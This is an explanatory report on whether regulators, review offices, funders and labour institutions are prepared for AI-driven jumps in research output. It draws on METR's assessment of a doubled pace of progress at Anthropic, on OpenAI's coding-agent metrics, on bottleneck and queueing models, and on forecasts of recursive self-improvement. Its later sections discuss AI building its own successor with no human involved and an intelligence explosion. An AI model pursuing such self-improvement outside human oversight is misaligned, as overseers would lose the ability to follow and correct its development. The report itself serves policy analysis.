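# Are institutions prepared for sharp AI-driven gains in research output?

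## What does it mean for an institution to be prepared for a jump in research output?

An institution is prepared for a jump in research output if it can keep doing its job when far more research reaches it, or when the technology it oversees starts to change much faster. Research output means whatever a research team produces, including code, experiments, papers and findings. The question has become practical because frontier labs now use their own AI models to write code and run experiments, and research teams elsewhere use similar tools. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

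Four kinds of institution have to deal with the results.

- AI regulators set and enforce rules for AI developers, or test models for dangerous abilities. Among them are the European AI Office and two testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits in the Commerce Department. The laws are recent: a guide for lab staff among METR's *Notes* covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)
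- Agencies that approve products or handle findings decide whether a drug or a patent application meets a legal standard, or take in reports of things like software flaws and pass them to whoever must fix them.
- Research funders choose which proposals get money.
- Labour institutions, such as unemployment insurance, training programmes and unions, support workers when the demand for their work changes.

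Most of this work consists of people reading and deciding. Review capacity is the number of applications, reports, products or findings an institution can properly assess in a given period.

### Output, progress and the economy

People often conflate three quantities when they talk about AI "speeding up research". Output per researcher is how much one person produces in a given time. The pace of progress is how fast the technology improves. Economic effects are changes in GDP, wages and jobs. Any one of these can increase substantially while the others barely change.

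Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, works through an example. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But coding was only part of a researcher's job before AI, perhaps half. Under a standard economic model (Cobb–Douglas), the researcher's total output therefore rises by a factor of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, which AI assistants do not multiply. With weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, a split Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the 2.8-fold gain makes research as a whole about 1.8 times faster. The same lab in the same quarter can therefore show an 8-fold gain in code, a 2.8-fold gain in researcher output and a 1.8-fold gain in research speed. Kwa's central estimate for researcher output is a little lower, about 2.5, to allow for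 AI code that is wordier or less useful than earlier code.

The 1.8 is an estimate of AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up the development of better AI. It excludes the effect of buying more chips. Compute is tripling every year, and Kwa estimates that this alone raises effective research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Anthropic's safety policy makes the same distinction. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy sets a threshold at a doubled pace of progress, and the doubling counts only if it plausibly comes from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, according to a METR analysis covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

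Pace is hard to measure directly. One measure is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. The computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Another is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use both measures and treat economic output separately. In their model, research inputs produce better algorithms, algorithms and training compute produce more capable AI, and capable AI produces economic output. The last link can be weak, because AI might become very good at the skills that improve AI, where a computer can often check the answer, and much less good at other work that people pay for. Cunningham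 and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

An institution that waits for AI's gains to appear in economic figures may prepare too late. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that "weak links", the tasks AI cannot yet do, delay the large economic gains but may make the dangers arrive sooner. Growth needs nearly every link to improve, whereas an attacker can do great damage by using AI to break just one. An agency that handles software flaws could be overwhelmed in a year when GDP growth is normal.

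Different kinds of institution also need to watch different things. Approval agencies and funders have to handle the volume of output, whether or not it amounts to progress. AI regulators have to follow the pace of progress. Labour institutions need to watch mainly the economic effects, which may appear in particular occupations well before national totals.

### The bottleneck formula

Why does an eightfold gain in one activity shrink so much on the way to the final result? The rest of the work still takes as long as before. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process, and it limits how much a speed-up elsewhere can help. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

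overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 60 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, those hours shrink to 6 and the project takes 46 hours, an overall gain of about 2.2 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, limiting the gain to 2.5 times. The limit is lower when *p*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, is smaller. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a twentyfold gain on a fifth of the work, which makes the whole project 1.235 times faster. However fast AI does that fifth, the overall gain cannot exceed 1.25 times.

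The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument, now known as Amdahl's law, in 1967 about machines with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to office work, treating human judgement as the slow part. AI agents can divide the routine subtasks among themselves, but a person still has to think through whatever is new in a task, and adding agents does not speed that up.

The formula wrongly treats the project as a fixed list of steps done one after another. In Kwa's figures, code output rose eightfold. It could at most have doubled if coding was half the job and research always needed coding and other work in the old proportions. So either much of the new code is padding or researchers have changed what they do, and probably both. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point against Amdahl in 1988, arguing that people with a faster machine tend to take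 on more work rather than finish the old work sooner. Kwa reports that METR's staff now have AI build things nobody would have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project, or a full reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, keeps the formula's two factors, the share of research tasks AI performs and its productivity at them, and adds the strength of the bottlenecks, which he treats as varying by field. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) has a similar list for the whole economy. It seems right to use the formula this way, as a guide to where bottlenecks will limit a gain, with numbers that depend on how easily people can work around the slow step.

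Gustafson's point is the worrying one for reviewers. Progress in a field might rise modestly while the number of documents rises by a large factor, and a weak application can take as long to read as a strong one.

### Why a review office fails suddenly

Suppose an office can close 100 cases a month. Applications arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from filing to decision, in months, is

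1 / (capacity − arrivals).

| Arrivals per month | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 days | 1 |
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |
| 120 | no stable average | grows by 20 a month |

An increase in arrivals from 80 to 95, less than a fifth, makes the wait four times as long because examiners cannot save idle time from a quiet week for a busy one. An office with plenty of slack has enough quiet weeks to clear its backlog, but an office near full capacity has hardly any, so each busy spell adds to the backlog left by the last.

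At 120 arrivals a month, the backlog grows by 20 cases a month for as long as the surge lasts. After a year, 240 cases are waiting, or nearly two and a half months of work. Even if arrivals then fall back to 80 a month, the office reduces the backlog by only 20 cases a month and needs another year to clear it.

The days in the table are not a forecast, because real offices have many examiners and several stages of review, and their cases take weeks of work. But the shape of the curve carries over. Pooling many examiners behind one queue keeps waits short for longer, but makes the eventual rise even more abrupt. The usual statistics may also give little warning. An office that receives 95 cases a month closes about 95 a month, more than it did before, so an annual count of decisions would show a record year. The time to a decision and the number of unopened cases are better signs of trouble.

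The office can use AI too, so whether it keeps up depends on how its gain compares with the applicants'. If applicants become 2.2 times as productive, as in the 60% example, and file in proportion, an office that used to receive 80 cases a month now gets about 174. Suppose rules on hearings, signatures and notice periods mean that AI can help with only 30% of the office's own work. A tenfold gain on that part then raises its capacity from 100 cases a month to about 137, so the backlog grows by about 37 cases a month even though both sides have the same tools.

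### The pacing problem

The worry that public institutions fall behind technology is much older than current AI. In 2007, Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, was already treating "the law lags behind technology" as a commonplace. This worry is usually called the pacing problem, and the standard reference is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*, a 2011 book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Joseph Herkert. The claim is that technologies develop at an accelerating pace while legislatures, agencies and courts stay as slow as they were or get slower, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under no rules at all.

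Bennett Moses did not think it was enough to draft laws in general terms so that they survive the next invention, though this is a popular remedy. Careful drafting may deal properly with today's technologies, but it does not work well when technology keeps changing, and she looked to the wider set of institutions that keep the law up to date. Her view is a good reason to examine the capacity of agencies as well as the wording of statutes.

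AI research adds a complication because its pace may change. Suppose new rules always arrive three years late. If progress doubles in speed, those three years bring as much change as six did before, so the regulator falls further behind even though it is no slower. Nobody knows how much the pace will change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the uncertainty as creating "extreme planning challenges for policymakers and institutions", since decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up AI research also helps bring about the next.

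Two broad ways to narrow the gap are to speed up institutions and to slow down the technology. Slowing the technology is called "pacing", as distinct from the "pacing problem", and means deliberately limiting the speed of some AI development, usually automated AI research.

### Four tests

An institution is prepared for a jump in research output if it can notice the change, judge it, act on it in time, and pay for the response.

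To see a jump in research output, an institution needs access to information. Much of the relevant activity is internal deployment, a lab's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. A regulator that examines only released products will learn of it late. One remedy is an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a lab, but the public may still learn little. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

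Judging is hard even for people who have the data. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. An AI regulator needs staff who can weigh such evidence. To judge its cases, a grant or patent office mostly needs enough review capacity to read each one properly.

To act in time, an institution needs legal powers and the ability to respond quickly relative to the problem. If the office with 120 arrivals takes 18 months to recruit and train new examiners, 360 cases will be waiting when they start. Institutions can avoid some of the delay by agreeing in advance on a trigger, which is a measurable condition, and on the response it sets off. The argument about what to do then takes place before the emergency.

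Preparing for a surge also costs money. To keep decisions at a day and a half if arrivals doubled from 80 to 160, the example office would need capacity for 180 cases a month. If the surge never came, more than half of that capacity would stand idle, and a finance ministry would be right to question the spending. This risk makes low-regret measures appealing, since they cost little or bring benefits even if the feared acceleration does not happen.

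An institution needs to pass all four tests, since a regulator can make little use of good information without powers, or of powers without staff. Whether it passes also depends on the size of the jump. The office with 80 cases and room for 100 can absorb a 10% rise, with longer waits, but a rise of a third would put it permanently over capacity.

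## How much more are frontier research teams producing with AI?

The best public estimate, which covers only Anthropic, is that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. AI is probably the main reason. The labs' counts of code written and agents run have grown far more, but they are a poor guide to how much faster the technology is improving.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

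METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a total effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and analyzed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's detailed summary, adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

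The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The trend line through the scores of successive Anthropic models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the noise in the scores under one way of analysing them. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the 1.9 is an artefact, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, is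 that progress has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that about 80% of this speedup is due to AI. Its staff are confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, does not explain the change, but they think other factors unrelated to AI helped in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. That estimate is also the hardest number to check because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

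The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Automation may be closer than it looks, or the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The strongest models also score near the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves little room to show a difference. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to messier work.

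Still, the finding changed the views of people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card, or safety document, released with Opus 5.5. METR staff also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

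### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI has published two sets of measurements of its own researchers. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) includes a comparison of the hours worked by the company's research staff and its coding agents. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

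These numbers go out of date in weeks. By October median use was $2,400 a day and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson reports the growth rate in the title of an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens, the word fragments that models produce, in June 2026 as in November 2025. These figures all measure consumption of AI, not research output. Spending can rise because a newer model costs more or because an agent takes a longer route to the same answer, and OpenAI says that changes in models and agent behaviour partly explain the increase.

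A few of the September measurements come closer to measuring research output. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI also had much more compute to run them on. Researchers posted fewer requests for help on one of the main internal support channels. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. The fall in attendance is a small piece of evidence, but it is persuasive because nobody was trying to make that number look good.

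Humans still decide what to research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

OpenAI's November 2026 sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, looks at how often the agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes gives the estimates.

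| Time a person would need for the task | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

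OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents. If they have learned which jobs an agent can manage, success rates would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they now delegate more ambitious jobs, the table understates the improvement. The table also covers only jobs that researchers chose to delegate.

The company does not claim that research as a whole has sped up by anything like these multiples. In September it wrote that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and compute limits how many ideas they can test. This is the bottleneck formula applied to a lab. If an agent monitors training runs well but writes serving code badly, researchers will spend the time it saves them on serving code.

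### From code to research

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing (covered by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026) that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate, so any mistakes they make in judging research would affect it.

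The 45-fold figure is for code per engineer relative to 2024, while the eightfold rise from the second quarter is for merged code per contributor relative to 2021–2024. Because the measures and baselines differ, the two figures don't show that code output grew more than fivefold over the summer.

Data from ordinary companies show more clearly whether extra code leads to more finished work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, and compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted late or never. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests (batches of code submitted for review) by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tickets that engineers close once code is in use, rose too little to distinguish from no change, and the estimates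 rule out a gain of more than 12%.

The tickets had not become bigger either. The new code was getting stuck in review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent more of the code back. These firms are not frontier labs, and the data end before the strongest agents arrived. But the study shows a bottleneck forming around the people who check the work, in an industry that can reorganise much more freely than a patent office.

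### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

Kwa estimated that an eightfold increase in merged code corresponds to about 2.8 times the output per researcher. Nobody knows how well extra code can substitute for thinking, discussion or experiments, but Kwa argues that this hardly matters for an increase of about that size.

The estimated gain per researcher is similar whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to whatever is now holding them up. Total code can then rise eightfold only if coding has become more than 20 times faster per hour. The hours saved are very valuable, and the gain per researcher is about 2.7. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so part of the eightfold rise comes from longer hours and less from speed. The gain is then about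 2.9. The estimate would change substantially, to 4, only if code could replace all other work perfectly.

The more serious doubts concern Kwa's assumptions that a line of code written now is worth as much as one written before, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. AI tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, developers allowed to use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for a finished piece of work, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Researchers also now ask for code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and they may spend extra time coding because it has become more fun.

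METR's own staff disagree on these points. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on Kwa's draft, thought Kwa was wrong to conclude so much from a single metric. Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the argument for a more than twofold gain no longer holds. The table applies Kwa's simple model to each view, then adds his allowance for compute.

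| View of the new code | Useful code | Output per researcher | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times as wordy, half of it nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa argues convincingly that wordiness cannot account for most of the rise in code per person at Anthropic, which was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, and newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. His answer on low-value code, which gets more common as code gets easier to produce, is weaker. But his model counts only AI's help with coding, so the true gain could be higher than any row of the table. A central guess of a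 little over two for the spring of 2026 seems reasonable, though the bottom row is hard to dismiss.

A lab could narrow the range with little effort by taking samples of code written before and after it adopted AI, cutting each to the fewest lines that still do the job, and comparing how much is left.

The same treatment does not work well for the 45-fold figure. Kwa's result is stable only because eight happens to be near the point where the effects cancel. At 45, a range of assumptions that barely changed the earlier answer produces estimates from about 3.7 to about 9.5 times the output per researcher, before any discount for wordy or useless code.

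### Working back from a doubling

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, instead asks how much faster researchers must be working if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each accounted for half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

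Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute does not speed up, the pace of research grows only with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates a labour gain of perhaps ten times, but calls the number very uncertain. A tenfold gain here means that the team gets ten days of experience per calendar day, which is worth more than a team ten times the size.

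The labour estimates of 2.8, from Kwa, and 10 differ less in the pace of progress they imply, because extra labour adds less and less when compute is fixed. Kwa's figure makes research 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of progress, the models then improve about 1.4 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 that METR's estimate implies for AI's contribution. A lower number from Kwa is unsurprising, since the data stop in June and leave out all help beyond coding. The choice between 2.8 and 10 therefore matters less to a regulator that follows the pace of progress than to an office that has to read what the researchers produce.

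### Asking the researchers

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up may be unreliable. The best-known evidence for this is METR's 2025 trial, which randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

The trial is now outdated as evidence about speed, and METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) already called it a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI accelerates software developers, and its November assessment found that AI was speeding up a whole lab. The trial's other finding, that people are bad at judging their own gains, has held up better.

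METR has since applied that lesson in reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the company's models were far from automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

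Later claims point the other way. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, responds to a self-reported fourfold gain. It asks Anthropic to define exactly what it is measuring and suggests that a third party run the surveys. By the autumn, informal self-reports from Anthropic staff had reached about twelvefold, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. Both numbers are rough, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

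OpenAI asked researchers how much they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer, as EconoTimes reports it, was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Someone who is indifferent between a full team without agents and 60% of that team with them is treating the agents as multiplying headcount by about 1.7, far less than a factor of twelve. The companies and the questions differ, and the trade was hypothetical, but people asked what they would sacrifice have to think about what they would lose in a way that people asked "how much faster are you?" do not.

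Records of the work itself may eventually measure the gain from AI better than asking staff does. Amy Deng at METR tried this approach with 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the method gives only an upper limit on the gain.

### Is the speed-up visible from outside?

The case for a doubling depends partly on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Released models alone leave reasonable doubt that much has changed. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real but concedes that the public data can be read as a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7x to about 1.9x.

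AI progress has also nearly doubled in pace before without researchers needing AI to speed it up, apparently because of a single change in method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

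METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it lies almost entirely within the faster era. This weakens the worry that an unusually slow baseline is inflating the recent figures. But the earlier speedup also shows that a steeper line on a benchmark chart does not identify its cause, and outsiders depend on METR's reading of evidence they cannot see to identify it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that even in 2024, progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

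### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons measure what models can do, regardless of who is using them. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was a little over six months.

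The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because models could already do nearly all of the old tasks. In early 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Few of the tasks were very long, and for many of those METR had guessed the human completion time instead of measuring it. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

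Forecasters can easily overreact to a single reading of this kind. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By November the public models had reached 27 hours, close to the original forecast, though on a different set of tasks.

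Researchers can't assume that an agent with a 27-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of finishing three days of their work. At OpenAI in October, agents working without help completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. Those tasks came from real projects, with unstated requirements and code that other people depend on, where a result that passes an automatic test may still be unusable. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code by recent agents that passed the tests in a standard benchmark.

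## How much time do institutions have?

AI regulators may have only a year or two to prepare for AI that does most AI research. Labour institutions probably have longer. Neither estimate is firm, because forecasters disagree about whether AI's help with research will keep raising the pace of progress, and about how soon better AI will change the rest of the economy. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI improves itself, while others look at the same facts and see a useful tool, like the spreadsheet that replaced paper.

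### The fast view

Cotra starts from METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, and infers that AI makes the company's researchers about ten times as fast. That gain could then compound, because faster researchers produce better models sooner, and those models speed up the researchers further. If nothing interrupts this loop, a "naive extrapolation" leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

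A loop like this could finish so soon if each speed-up shortens the time to the next. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, suggests that this year's twofold speed-up may lead to a fourfold one and then an eightfold one. Suppose that each doubling requires as much progress as used to take a year. At twice the old pace, getting from twofold to fourfold takes six months. The next doubling takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and the total never exceeds a year however many follow. This result is very sensitive to how much the pace changes at each step.

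| Change in pace after each year's worth of progress | Time needed for five years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 12 months |
| Rises by half | 16 months |
| Rises by a tenth | 25 months |
| Stays at twice the old pace | 30 months |
| Falls by a fifth | 49 months |

The one-year forecast requires four things to be true. AI has to be the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, each new model has to add about as much speed as the last even though good ideas are getting harder to find, and a shortage of computing power must not slow progress. AI that is excellent at AI research must also become excellent at everything else. But even if the gains don't compound, a pace that stays doubled would leave regulators further behind.

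William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimated that the total thinking done by AI was growing about 25-fold a year. At that rate, AI work equivalent to 1% of human research would match all human research within a year and a half, and be 25 times as large a year after that. They expected governments to face new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and a race for resources in space in quick succession. They did not think people could leave all of the decisions about these to future AI systems.

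Their argument is mostly about how much thinking will be available, but researchers may not be able to use it all at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts also need to estimate how quickly technology improves our ability to use large amounts of research effort in parallel. A thousand extra researchers can't do much on a project where each experiment depends on the result of the last.

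The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved to the fast view largely because of mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours this year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) concedes that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems and has not yet opened up new fields. But this matters less in AI research, because labs care whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and do not need a theory of why. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If so, a patient search of known ideas might yield a great deal.

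Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, take the fast view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a lab would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

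The group reached that date using four methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automated work gives late 2027, and extending Anthropic staff's own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. All four methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR reported. Such a large surprise is a reason both to move the model's dates earlier and to doubt the model, and the group is still working out what went wrong.

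### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods, the building of products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They think adoption limits how fast the effects arrive, because workers have to learn new habits, firms have to reorganise, and in areas such as medicine somebody has to show that a system is safe. Such a slow change would give institutions time to learn from experience, as they did with earlier technologies.

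Electricity is the best-known precedent for this kind of delay, and the economic historian Paul David gave the standard account in 1990. Central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. The big jump in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, four decades after the power stations opened.

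The delay came mostly from factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine, so owners packed the machines close to the shaft, often on several floors. Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor saved little, because the shafts and the crowding remained. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap one that still worked. Fast-growing industries electrified first because they were building new plants anyway.

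For software, a delay of a few years seems more likely than one of forty. A software firm has no shafts to remove, and it can give everyone a new tool overnight. In Chen and Stratton's study, the extra code got stuck in review, so the firms resembled a factory that had kept its old shafts. But a firm can reorganise its reviews in months, and new firms can design their work around AI from the start. Frontier labs resemble the fast-growing industries in David's account. The precedent fits hospitals, courts and ministries better, since they have laws and long-established procedures to change, and often no competitor to force them.

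Evidence about research itself also supports the slow view. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, describes an experiment in which two agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day. When reviewers criticised their work, the agents added caveats but did not change direction. These are failures of judgement. AI would need good judgement to run a whole research programme, and faster adoption would not provide it.

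### Competing forecasts

The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much later than the AI Futures Project expects. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) compares his view with Kokotajlo's. The two disagree less than their reputations suggest. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Even in the slower forecast, AI can beat any video game on Steam by next year, and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

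Other forecasters give dates for somewhat different events. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) wrote that society may not be ready for AI that could build its own successor. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has both inside knowledge and a stake in the company's success. A February model by Kwa, listed among METR's notes, gives a later date than most, but it predates the evidence that the pace has doubled.

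| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, in METR's notes | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI could build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
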